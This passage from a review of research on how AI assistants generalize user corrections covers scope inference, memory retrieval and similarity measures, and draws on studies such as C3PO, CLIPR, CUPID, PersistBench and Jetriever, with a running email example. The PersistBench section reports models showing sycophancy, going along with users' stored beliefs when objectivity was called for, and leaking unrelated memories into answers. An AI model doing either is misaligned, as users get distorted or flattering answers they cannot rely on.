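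Emails that Maya didn't correct are therefore evidence too, but only if she would have objected to a fault in them. Suppose the assistant sent a supplier one long routine email and she didn't correct it. If she corrects 80% of the faults that matter to her, the probability of her silence is 0.2 under "all emails" and "routine emails", and 1 under "routine emails to colleagues". Starting from one third each, the probability that email 1 is covered falls from 66.7% to 28.6%. If she corrects only half of such faults, it falls to 50%. If she never read the email, it stays at 66.7%. CIPHER's rule that a nearly unedited draft counts as approval makes sense only for a user who corrects almost every fault that matters to them.

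Many corrections fall somewhere between strong and weak sampling. Three complaints in one afternoon about the same email thread, for instance, are hardly three independent pieces of evidence. Navarro and colleagues handle this with a number θ, the probability that a given example really was drawn from the true set. For any scope *h* that contains *x*, the likelihood becomes:

P(*x* | *h*) = (1 − θ)/*N* + θ/|*h*|

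*N* is the number of possible situations, here 100, and |*h*| is the size of the scope. θ = 1 gives strong sampling and θ = 0 gives weak sampling. With θ = 0.5, the probability that email 1 is covered is 33.3% after one correction and 3.7% after three. With θ = 0.1, the probabilities are 53.1% and 26.9%.

In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most people generalized as if they assumed some mixture of the two, but the mixture varied widely between people. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach found that people follow the size principle more often when strong sampling is explicit, though not consistently. A developer therefore can't copy a standard human value for θ. They would do better to estimate it from the user's own record of which emails the assistant wrote, which the user opened and which the user changed.

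### Feedback that spreads too far

An LLM that finds a correction in its input has to judge how far it applies without being given any such calculation. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) showed early on that models tend to apply feedback too widely. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 100 pieces of feedback meant to apply only in some contexts, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. They wrote half of the feedback themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest.

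They tested each piece of feedback on in-scope, near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. For example, one piece of feedback was to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. A request for a basic Queue class in Python is in scope, and a question about when the Haitian revolution began is out of scope. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near-scope, because it looks relevant but the feedback doesn't apply to it.

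Their method, C3PO, turns a sentence of feedback into training data:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the feedback could apply and writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each category. Out-of-scope prompts come from an existing dataset.
2. The model answers all the prompts without seeing the feedback.
3. The model revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers on in-scope prompts and to keep its original answers on all the others.

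Step 4 minimizes a sum of three terms:

*L* = *L*_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ *L*_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ *L*_SFT(near-scope)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce given answers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves the model's old behaviour where the feedback doesn't apply.

Stephan and colleagues compared each adapted model with the original. In the table, "wanted change" measures how much better the model followed the feedback on in-scope prompts, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Unwanted change" measures how much its behaviour shifted, in either direction, on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so 0 is ideal. The overall score is the average of the wanted change and (1 − the unwanted change).

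| Method | Wanted change | Unwanted change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| SFT on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| SFT on revised answers, plus prompts where the feedback doesn't apply | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
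| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt produced the largest wanted change but also a lot of unwanted change, even though the prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant. When the model first reasoned about relevance, the unwanted change fell by half, but the wanted change also fell by about 40%. C3PO kept most of the wanted change and produced much less unwanted change.

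However, each piece of feedback was supposed to come with a context, so the experiment mostly tested whether a model respects a stated scope, which is easier than inferring an unstated one. C3PO also learns the boundary from prompts that GPT-4 wrote. For "keep it short", GPT-4 would have had to decide whether a confirmation to a supplier is in-scope or near-scope, which is what Maya's assistant doesn't know.

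C3PO needs a new dataset and a training run for each piece of feedback. Stephan and colleagues found that they could train on two pieces separately and add the weight changes together with almost no loss, though they tried this on only ten pairs. More recent work on latent preferences, discussed below, stores learned preferences as readable rules that software can revise without training. Stronger models still over-apply information about a user, as Claude Opus 5 did in Lu and colleagues' coffee example.

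### Stretching a few examples in robotics

In 2023, robotics researchers worked on under-application by trying to get a robot to extend a few examples to objects and tasks its user had never mentioned. The language models they used are now several generations old, but their experiments show how much generalization depends on finding the right feature.

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built *TidyBot*, a robot that puts household objects away. The user gives a few examples, an LLM summarizes them as a rule, and the robot applies the rule to new objects. In one example, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The LLM summarized this as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. When the LLM placed new clothes without first writing a summary, it put black and navy socks in the drawer,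 apparently because it sorted by type of garment rather than colour.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 written scenarios, with two example objects and two new objects for each storage place. The scenarios contained 672 new objects in total.

| How the system placed new objects | Correct |
|---|---|
| LLM's common sense, without the user's examples | 45.6% |
| Same place as the nearest example in WordNet, a hand-made taxonomy | 67.5% |
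| Same place as the nearest example by RoBERTa text embedding | 77.8% |
| LLM with the examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| Same place as the nearest example by CLIP embedding | 83.7% |
| LLM with its own summary | 91.2% |
| LLM with a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Wu and colleagues point out that embeddings capture many kinds of similarity but may miss the attribute that matters to a particular user, such as weight. The relevant attribute can also change with the decision. The LLM's rule for how to put away the same kinds of clothes was to place shirts and toss socks, which depended on the type of garment, not its colour.

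A summary can also be too narrow. Older LLMs tended to list the individual objects from the examples, which doesn't help with new objects. One of them, text-davinci-002, placed 84.1% of the example objects correctly but only 75.7% of the new ones.

The physical robot put away 85.0% of objects in eight real scenarios, each run three times. Errors in vision and handling caused the failures. The LLM chose the right place for every object the overhead camera had located, given the category the vision system reported.

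These results show that LLMs can find a useful rule in a few examples, but those examples were more informative than most corrections. The user gave them to illustrate a preference, and each storage place contrasted with the others. Every object also had to go somewhere, so the test had no cases in which the right response was not to apply the rule.

Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, worked with actual corrections. A person watched a robot arm and interrupted it when it made a mistake. In their main example, the robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer and starts by reaching for the scissors. The person tells it to open the drawer first, and later to move a little to the right.

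"Open the drawer first" should apply much more widely than "a little to the right." The first follows from the robot having only one arm, which affects many tasks, while the second concerns its grip on one kind of handle. The system, DROC, therefore has GPT-4 decide whether a correction is about the plan or about a movement. Once the plan or movement is finished, GPT-4 reviews the exchange, reasons about what kinds of knowledge would carry over to similar tasks, and saves the specific values. A user's preference or a limit of the robot can then apply across tasks, while a grip or a pulling distance stays tied to a type of task or object.

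For plans, Zha and colleagues taught the robot on one task and tested it on another, with three trials for each pair. For example, DROC was meant to learn from a correction about where to put scissors that the user wanted stationery in the white drawer, and to use this when clearing a table. The comparison system stored the old plan and reused it without extracting general knowledge. The table shows the average number of corrections people had to make on the new task.

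| What the correction was about | DROC | Reusing old plans |
|---|---|---|
| User preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whether a plan is feasible | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| Facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

There were seven task pairs, so each average comes from only a few trials. The generalization from scissors to stationery matched what the researchers intended, but a user who keeps only sharp objects in the white drawer could have given the same correction. For that user, a robot that filled the drawer with pens would have applied the correction too broadly.

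The same ambiguity affected the robot's movements. In one task, the robot hung cups on a rack, and its earlier experience included cups of different colours, some upright and some upside down. An upright cup has to be turned over first, so the relevant experience was with cups in the same orientation, whatever their colour. DROC compared images of the cups to find that experience, and Zha and colleagues report that it did worse without this comparison.

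### Preferences outside the situations they came from

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) directly tests how well learned preferences carry over to new situations. Its system, CLIPR, keeps a short numbered list of plain-language rules. It gets the rules from an initial conversation and revises them when the user's feedback shows that something is wrong.

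The process starts with sample requests and possible actions, but no indication of which action the user would prefer. An LLM looks for features on which the actions differ, such as the temperature or sweetness of a drink. It asks the user about each feature that the conversation hasn't settled, and then writes the rules. One user who wanted cold drinks and no caffeine after 2 pm got the rules "Always serve drinks cold" and "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine." Even in this short example, the second rule changed the user's cutoff from 2 pm to lunch.

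CLIPR then makes decisions in batches and receives feedback on each one. At regular intervals, it compares the latest accuracy with the average so far. If accuracy has fallen by more than α standard deviations, an LLM checks whether the rules are at fault and may send the user a question. A proposed revision replaces the old rules only if it does at least as well on the decisions made since the last review. When a simulated user deliberately gave false answers, 25 of 33 proposed revisions failed this test.

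The test on past decisions resembles weak sampling, because it checks only whether a rule fits those decisions. "Be brief on routine matters" and "be brief with colleagues on routine matters" would both pass if every email so far had gone to a colleague. To avoid choosing the wrong rule, CLIPR relies on its initial questions, in which users can state the scope themselves.

The figures below are average accuracies over four LLMs on three adapted benchmarks with simulated users. CIPHER's are for the better of two versions.

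| Benchmark | No information about the user | TidyBot's summaries | CIPHER | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50.3% | 75.3% | 72.8% | 83.3% |
| Tidying a house | 28.0% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 31.0% | 57.7% | 67.1% |

In the object-fetching task, the user had a strict order of preference within each category, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite. Using TidyBot's summaries there was hardly better than using no information about the user.

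Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 participants, who talked to each system about their kitchen preferences. Fourteen test scenarios resembled the ones the systems had learned from. Another 41 changed the social setting, time, objects or dietary category, or took place outside the kitchen. GATE, another system in the comparison, asks open-ended questions and keeps the transcript instead of writing rules.

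| Scenarios | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those used for learning | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Different from those used for learning | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's rules clearly still worked in new situations, but its advantage shrank there, and only the difference from CIPHER was statistically significant. All three systems also did better on the unfamiliar scenarios than on the familiar ones, which suggests that the unfamiliar ones were easier. The results with simulated users support this, since LLMs with no information about the user got 55.4% of the familiar scenarios right and 78.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Common sense was enough for most of the unfamiliar scenarios, so learned preferences could help only a little.

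The unfamiliar scenarios were also built so that the original preference still applied, so they tested whether a rule was applied widely enough but not whether it was applied too widely. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume relatively stable preferences and leave more complex conditional ones to future work. Maya's preference is conditional, since she wants some routine emails short and others full.

### Narrowing the scope cheaply

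Stating a reason takes the user only a few words and can identify the relevant feature. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of Maya saying "this is routine" is 60% if she meant routine emails, 20% if she meant only routine emails to colleagues, and 5% if she meant all emails. Multiplying these figures into the strong-sampling calculation lowers the probability of "all emails" from 7.4% to 1.4% and raises that of "routine emails" from 18.5% to 42.3%. The chance that the correction covers email 1 rises from 25.9% to 43.7%. A reason can therefore make one broad scope less likely and still extend the correction further than the example alone would suggest.

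A contrasting example can rule out some scopes entirely. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, call it a robust finding that negative observations make people less willing to generalize. In another experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 100 students saw 20 small birds with a certain kind of blood, and half of them then saw five other animals without it. The five animals sharply reduced generalization among students who believed that the researchers had sampled only small birds. They made no clear difference among students who believed that the researchers had sampled only animals with that blood, because these students had already taken the absence of other animals as a sign that those animals lacked it. A contrasting example is therefore most useful when the earlier corrections give little evidence of where the scope ends, as with an assistant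 that has written only to colleagues.

Correction B, about the cancelled order, provides such a contrast, and it came from ordinary use. It rules out "all emails" and "routine emails", so the calculation would now give "routine emails to colleagues" a probability of 100%.

That certainty is false because the list of scopes was too short. "Routine emails without bad news" also fits both corrections. If this scope covers 35 of every 100 emails and starts out as likely as the others, strong sampling gives it a probability of 22% and "routine emails to colleagues" 78%. Weak sampling gives each of them 50%.

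The smaller scope isn't necessarily safer. "Routine emails to colleagues" includes email 3, which tells a colleague about a cancelled meeting, so the size principle here favours keeping that email brief even though it contains bad news. The principle accounts for how many emails a scope contains, but not for whether Maya would care about the differences between them. The two remaining scopes also differ on email 1, which only "routine emails without bad news" covers. If those are the only candidates, Maya's reaction to either email would show whether the other should be brief.

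## Finding the past corrections that matter

Maya's assistant has only two corrections so far, so it can read both before it writes an email. After a year it may have hundreds, and the software will have to choose a few to put in the model's input. Most systems choose the corrections most similar to the new situation, so their choices depend on how they measure similarity.

### Counting shared factors

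One simple measure divides the number of factors that two emails share by the number that appear in either email. The result is 0 if they share no factors and 1 if their factors are the same. Email 3, which tells a long-standing colleague that a routine meeting is cancelled, has all four factors. Correction A has all of them except bad news, so it scores 3/4 = 0.75. Correction B has only the routine matter and the bad news, so it scores 2/4 = 0.50.

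Correction A is therefore the nearest case, and an assistant that copied it would keep email 3 brief. But the one factor A lacks is bad news, which is what Maya cared about in correction B. The measure counts it as one mismatch among four factors.

A developer can make some mismatches count for more by giving each factor *i* a weight *w*ᵢ. For a new situation *x* and a stored case *c*, the similarity becomes:

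S(*x*, *c*) = (sum of *w*ᵢ over factors in both *x* and *c*) / (sum of *w*ᵢ over factors in either)

The table compares weighting all factors equally with giving bad news a weight of 3 and every other factor a weight of 1.

| New email | A, equal weights | B, equal weights | A, bad news weighted 3 | B, bad news weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Email 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
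| Email 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With the extra weight, correction B becomes the nearest case for email 3. If bad news has weight *w*, correction A scores 3/(3 + *w*) and correction B scores (1 + *w*)/(3 + *w*), so B is nearer whenever *w* is greater than 2.

The hard part is knowing that *w* should be greater than 2. Giving extra weight to whatever the user mentioned doesn't help here. Maya mentioned the routine matter in correction A and the bad news in correction B. If the software triples the weight of the factor she named in each correction, email 3 scores 5/6 = 0.83 with A and 4/6 = 0.67 with B, so A is still the nearest. Correction B contains the missing information, because that order was routine too and Maya still wanted a full email. But to use it, the software has to look at what Maya wanted in each case as well as the factors.

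The weights would also have to change with the decision, since bad news is irrelevant to a correction about how to write dates.

### Comparing embeddings

Few LLM agents keep lists of factors. They store text, turn it into embeddings and compare those. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe the standard procedure in personal agents, which ranks memories by cosine similarity:

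S(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *q* is the embedding of the request and *v* is the embedding of a memory. To find *q* · *v*, the software multiplies each number in *q* by the number in the same position in *v* and adds up the results. It then divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, ‖*q*‖ and ‖*v*‖. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software passes the *k* highest-scoring memories to the model.

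Maya's factors can be treated as a very small embedding. Its four positions are internal recipient, routine matter, long-standing relationship and bad news, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Email 3 is then (1, 1, 1, 1), correction A is (1, 1, 1, 0) and correction B is (0, 1, 0, 1). Email 3 has a cosine similarity of 3/(2 × √3) = 0.87 with A and 2/(2 × √2) = 0.71 with B, so A again ranks first.

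A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, and none has a label like "bad news", so a developer who knows that bad news matters to Maya can't just find the right number and raise its weight.

Many systems add a second search that looks for shared words. The usual method, BM25, gives more credit for rare words than for common ones. Vahdat and Vaezipoor combine the two searches by adding up a score based on rank:

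RRF = 1/(60 + rank by embedding) + 1/(60 + rank by BM25)

A memory that comes third in both searches scores 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0307 for one that comes first in one search and tenth in the other. This scoring protects against errors in a single search, but it can't find a correction that shares neither words nor subject matter with the request.

### Similar in what respect?

Philosophers doubted similarity long before anyone computed it from embeddings. Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, called it "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". He argued that anyone who says two things are similar has to say in what respects, just as anyone who says something is moving has to say relative to what. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, her listener learns little until she adds that both are keen chess players, and once she has said that, the word "similar" adds nothing.

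Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) argue in *Respects for Similarity* that any two things share an arbitrary number of properties and differ in an arbitrary number of others. A similarity score based on shared properties therefore depends on which properties someone chose to count, and that choice needs its own explanation.

Maya's emails show how easily the choice of factors can change which correction is nearest. Suppose the developer had described bad news with three factors instead of one: "cancels something", "disappoints the reader" and "calls for an explanation". The emails would be the same, but splitting the factor into three has the same effect as tripling its weight. Email 3 would now share three of six factors with correction A and four of six with correction B, so B would be the nearest case.

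Defenders of similarity can point out that people agree fairly well when they rate how similar things are, and that these ratings help predict how people sort things into categories. Medin and colleagues give the critics' answer that researchers and participants may share assumptions about which features matter. Researchers may also test only the situations in which their favourite features are important. The same worry applies to tests of memory software. If most of a benchmark's questions name the thing to remember, its results will overstate how well similarity search works.

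Context removes some of the freedom in judging similarity that worried Goodman. In one experiment that Medin and colleagues describe, people judged a raccoon and a snake to be much more similar when given the context of pets than when given no context. Goals and knowledge also matter. Novices sorted physics problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by underlying principles.

In their reply, Medin and colleagues argue that comparing two things also helps to settle which respects count, because people line up the parts of one with the parts of the other. *Similarity, interactive activation, and mapping* supports this with a model of human judgments in which shared features count for more if they belong to corresponding parts. For example, two emails may both contain the word "cancelled", but if one cancels a meeting and the other mentions a cancelled train in its last line, the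 match should count for little.

This answers Goodman's claim that similarity is empty, but it only partly solves the assistant's problem. The assistant knows from the task that it is comparing emails to decide how long one should be, but it doesn't know which features affect the length Maya prefers.

### Comparing relations

Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory describes how people match things when they draw analogies. It distinguishes attributes, which describe one object ("X is large"), from relations, which connect two or more ("X is larger than Y"). When someone says that an atom is like the solar system, they mean that electrons go round the nucleus as planets go round the sun, not that the nucleus is hot and yellow.

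In Gentner's theory, a comparison works roughly as follows:

1. Describe the old and new situations in terms of objects, attributes and relations.
2. Pair each object *b* in the old situation with an object M(*b*) in the new one that plays the same role, even if the two have different attributes.
3. Look for relations that hold in both. If R(*b*₁, *b*₂) is true in the old situation, check whether R(M(*b*₁), M(*b*₂)) is true in the new one.
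4. Prefer matches in which the relations are themselves connected, for instance because one causes another.
5. Use the match to make an inference. If a further relation is connected to the matched ones in the old situation, assume that it holds in the new one too.

In correction B, Maya's email told a customer that an order they were counting on was off, which disappointed them. Email 3 will tell a colleague that a meeting they are counting on is off. If we pair the customer with the colleague and the order with the meeting, the relations match, and we can infer that the colleague will be disappointed too. The email in correction A had the same kind of recipient as email 3, but that is mostly a match of attributes, and nobody was losing anything they had counted on. Structure mapping therefore favours correction B.

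The result still depends on how the situation is described. Somebody has to write down that the colleague is counting on the meeting, and the email may not mention it. A different writer could describe the recipient by the relation "works with Maya", which would count in favour of correction A. Shared structure can also mislead. If Maya cancels a newspaper subscription, the publisher also loses something it was counting on, but she may see no need for a full explanation.

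People are much better at using this kind of match than at finding it. Gick and Holyoak tested this with a medical puzzle. A patient has a tumour, and any ray strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups and sending them down different roads. *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983) reports that about 10% of people solved the puzzle without the story and about 30% after reading it. With a hint to use the story, about 75% solved it. Many participants could therefore apply the story but didn't think of it on their own, because its subject was unrelated to the puzzle's.

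In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993), Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus separately studied how people recall similar stories and how they judge the matches. Participants read a set of stories, then read new ones about a week later and wrote down any old story that came to mind. Some new stories had similar characters and objects to an old story but a different plot, while others had the same underlying plot with different characters and objects. Similarity of characters and objects had the largest effect on what participants recalled. But when they judged whether one story supported sound inferences about another, they relied on the underlying plot, and they often gave low ratings to the matches they had recalled.

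An embedding search resembles the recall stage of this experiment. It finds correction A for email 3 because both concern a colleague and a routine matter. A careful reader might then reject correction A, but can't consider a correction that the search never returned. Medin and colleagues mention a related result from visual comparison, in which shared relations influenced people more when they saw two figures together than when they saw them one second apart. It may therefore help to give an LLM the new situation and several old cases side by side, instead of relying on a search to compare relations.

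Gick and Holyoak also found that people who compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to use it on the tumour puzzle without a hint, apparently because the comparison gave them a general version of the idea. Software could do something similar when it stores corrections. If Maya objects to curt emails about a cancelled order, a delayed payment and a rejected proposal, an LLM could compare the three cases and save a description such as "tells someone about a setback". When Maya later needs an email about a cancelled meeting, a search is more likely to find that description than any of the three original cases.

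Some memory systems store connections between items directly. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that store people, events and preferences as points in a network. These systems often use similarity to find a starting point and then follow links to related memories. The assistant might start from the meeting, follow a link to other cancellations and reach correction B. This works only if the software created the link when it stored the correction, before there was any sign that it would be needed for email 3.

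### Choosing a case the agent can adapt

In *Adaptation-Guided Retrieval* (1998), Smyth and Keane argue that a case-based system should choose the case it can most easily adapt to the new problem, which may not be the most similar one. They worked on software design, where an old program might differ from a new specification in only one respect, but one that the system can't change. A program with more differences could be a better starting point if each is easy to fix.

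Their method brings knowledge about adaptation into the search. The system has a set of procedures for changing old solutions, each of which can handle certain kinds of difference. When it considers a case, it looks for procedures that could turn the old solution into one for the new problem. It drops cases that it can't adapt, estimates the cost of adapting the rest, and picks the cheapest:

best case = the *c* with the lowest cost(*c* → *x*), among the cases that the system can adapt to *x*

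For email 3, the assistant could start from the short update that Maya approved in correction A or from the fuller cancellation notice in correction B. The short update has no explanation or apology, so the assistant would have to write both. The cancellation notice already has them, so the assistant would only need to replace the order with the meeting and make the tone less formal for a colleague. Correction B takes less work to adapt, even though it shares fewer factors with email 3.

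This argument works only if the new email needs an explanation, and the assistant doesn't know that yet. If Maya wants email 3 brief, correction A is easier to adapt. Comparing the effort of adaptation is most useful once the assistant knows what the result should look like. Adaptation also takes much less effort than it did in 1998, because LLMs can rewrite almost any text. But it can still help to ask what would have to change between the old case and the new one, because this reveals differences that a single similarity score hides.

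### How well models find the right context

An alternative is to skip the search, put the whole history in the input and let the model work out which parts matter. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) tests this on 756 simulated histories in which a user's preferences depend on the context. In one example, a researcher wants to emphasize classical methods in a paper with Dr. Chen, after earlier disagreements, but computational methods in a paper with Dr. Park. The user never states these preferences outright but reveals them over several rounds of feedback on the assistant's drafts.

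Each history has eight earlier sessions and a new request that names the relevant person, place, tool or other context. The model must predict what the user will want this time. An LLM then splits the model's answer and the true preference into small requirements and compares them. Precision is the share of the model's requirements that belong to the true preference, and recall is the share of the true requirements that the model found, with half credit for partial matches. In another version, Kim and colleagues gave the model only the sessions that shared the new request's preference.

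| Model | Precision, all sessions | Recall, all sessions | Precision, relevant sessions only | Recall, relevant sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1% | 64.6% | 69.6% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2% | 45.1% | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 59.8% |

None of the ten models reached 50% precision or 65% recall, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on both. Removing the irrelevant sessions improved most models by about 20 to 30 points. The full histories averaged only about 8,000 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difficulty.

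Kim and colleagues read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's low-scoring answers and found that 86% of them used a preference from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B made this mistake in 40% of its low-scoring answers. In another 50%, it ignored past sessions and guessed from the request. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was better at using past sessions but often picked the wrong ones.

Models also seemed to rely more on recent sessions. They did better when the relevant sessions came near the end of the history, and most did best on histories in which the user had changed their mind, where the current preference is the latest one. Relying on recent sessions helps when a preference has changed, but hurts when an older correction fits the situation better, as correction A might if Maya's next email were another routine update to a colleague.

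Summarizing each session first helped the weaker models, mostly by raising recall. Precision remained low, so the summaries made preferences easier to extract but not to match with the right context. Writing a suitable response was less of a problem than finding the right preference. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the true preference, its responses scored 9.20 out of 10, and 6.46 when it worked from the full history.

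These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how often an agent would make the mistake today. But Lu and colleagues found that recent models still applied preferences where they didn't belong, even with only five memories to consider. CUPID was also easier than Maya's problem in one respect, because each preference depended on a single factor that the request named.

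### Raising the threshold

The software could return only memories above some level of similarity if irrelevant ones do harm. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this. One set of tests checks for leakage, in which a memory from one area of the user's life distorts an answer about another. A second checks whether the model uses memories it needs. A third checks for sycophancy, in which the model goes along with the user's stored beliefs when it should be objective.

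Some of the leaks come from superficial matches. In one test, a user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, and the memory includes the user's near-drowning and fear of deep water. Models brought up the phobia instead of just recommending films. In another, a friend has told the user "I just need some space to figure things out", which a former partner also said when breaking up with the user. The shared sentence led models to treat the friendship like the failed romance.

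Pulipaka and colleagues tried two filters on five models. The first computed the cosine similarity between each memory and the request and dropped memories below a threshold. The second had a separate LLM choose which memories to pass on. The table shows average failure rates.

| Filter | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, threshold 0 | 50% | 88% | 20% |
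| Similarity, threshold 0.6 | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| No LLM filter | 50% | not given | 19% |
| LLM filter | 31% | almost unchanged | 27% |

A threshold of 0.6 eliminated leakage, but also nearly all the benefit of having a memory. The LLM filter preserved much more of the benefit but left most of the leakage. No threshold can fully separate useful memories from harmful ones if some harmful memories are more similar to the request than some useful ones.

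The failure rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and counted a leakage test as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The memories they tested are mostly facts and beliefs, not corrections. The trade-off should still apply to corrections, because cosine similarity is computed the same way whatever the text is about.

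Prompts can also limit leakage. Telling models to ignore memories by default reduced it but also suppressed useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues used examples of failures to automatically develop a prompt for sorting memories into directly relevant, useful only for tone, and irrelevant. This prompt gave a better balance on average, largely because it worked well with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

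### Corrections that don't resemble the request

A similarity threshold is especially bad at finding corrections about style. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that embedding search misses formatting rules once the case base is large. In their example, a correction to put "USD" next to amounts of money comes from a report on one company and is needed for a report on another, Beta Inc. The rule is about currency symbols and the request is about Beta Inc., so their embeddings have little in common. Rules about content are easier to find. For instance, a correction about which measure of revenue to use will resemble a question about revenue.

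This may not matter when only a few corrections are stored, because even a poor match can rank in the top five. Raw retrieval scored 100% in a DC-Bench scenario that, judging by its label, tests recall of a table format. In the two scenarios labelled as having 50 and 100 corrections, it scored 0%, while forge_dc, the team's strongest system, scored 100%. These results fit the explanation, though they don't isolate the effect of formatting.

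To avoid the problem, forge_dc adds formatting rules at the start of every task instead of searching for them. This works for "put USD next to amounts", which rarely does harm. "Keep it short" is also about style, but it applies only in some situations, and an assistant that added it to every task would be curt with Maya's customers.

Another option is to compare the new situation with the old ones, as CIPHER does, rather than with the text of the corrections. This would retrieve correction A because the new email resembles the old update, even though "keep it short" resembles neither. But it brings back the earlier problem of deciding which resemblances between emails matter.

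### Scoring usefulness directly

In *Jetriever*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose to drop similarity altogether. Suppose a user who once mentioned a nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy is vital, but a search for text about macarons won't find the user's earlier mention of it.

An LLM could write extra search queries, but it would have to guess what might be in the memory. If the user says they are thinking of getting a cat, the LLM would need to think of lilies, which are poisonous to cats, along with allergies, lease terms, travel habits and everything else that might matter. There is no end to such guesses, whereas the number of stored memories is limited. Jetriever therefore checks every memory against the request:

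1. It pairs the request *q* with each stored exchange *m*.
2. A model called Jev estimates the probability that the exchange contains personal information needed for a correct, personalized response, including indirectly relevant information.
3. Jetriever ranks all the exchanges by this probability.
4. It passes the top five to the model that writes the answer.

Li and colleagues tested this on 125 requests from their own benchmark, InMind. For each request, one relevant exchange was hidden among 240 others.

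| Method | Relevant exchange ranked first | Relevant exchange in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Embeddings (MiniLM) | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Jetriever | 84.8% | 92.0% |

One user who asked about cold medicine had earlier mentioned high blood pressure, which rules out some common remedies. Jetriever ranked that earlier exchange first, while the embedding search ranked it 54th and BM25 178th. With Jetriever's top five exchanges, GPT-5-mini used the relevant fact properly in 76.0% of its answers, compared with 16.0% for the best of the other memory systems and searches, and 84.0% when it was given the fact directly.

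Knowledge of the world wasn't enough by itself. In a comparison on 20 of the requests, Jev and the ordinary LLM Qwen3.5-9B both put the relevant exchange in the top 50 in 90% of cases, but Jev ranked it first in 85% and Qwen in only 40%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to Jev's training, which aims to make its probabilities match how often it is right. An ordinary LLM tends to rate many memories as somewhat useful, which makes it hard to pick out the one that matters. Jetriever also did worse when it scored whole sessions instead of single exchanges, ranking the right one first only 49.6% of the time.

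The benchmark only includes cases where the relevant memory has no obvious connection with the request, which is where similarity search does worst. Every request also has a relevant memory, and Jetriever always returns five exchanges, at least four of which are from the background. We can therefore learn a lot about under-application from the experiment, but almost nothing about over-application. Jetriever might well find "put USD next to amounts" when someone asks for a report on Beta Inc., but Li and colleagues didn't test it on corrections.

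Cost rises in proportion to the number of memories. Scoring 241 exchanges cost less than one cent per request, and in a separate test, scoring 6,446 pairs took 90 seconds with 100 running at once. This is practical for a few hundred corrections, but probably not for a lifetime of conversations. A quick similarity search could narrow the list first, but Li and colleagues point out that it would discard the memories Jetriever was built to find.

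The method in Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Similarity*, called MemGate, keeps the similarity search and corrects its results. For each memory that the search returns, a small neural network looks at the embeddings of the request and the memory and produces a gate *g*, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. MemGate multiplies the memory's embedding by the gate, position by position (written ⊙), and computes the similarity again:

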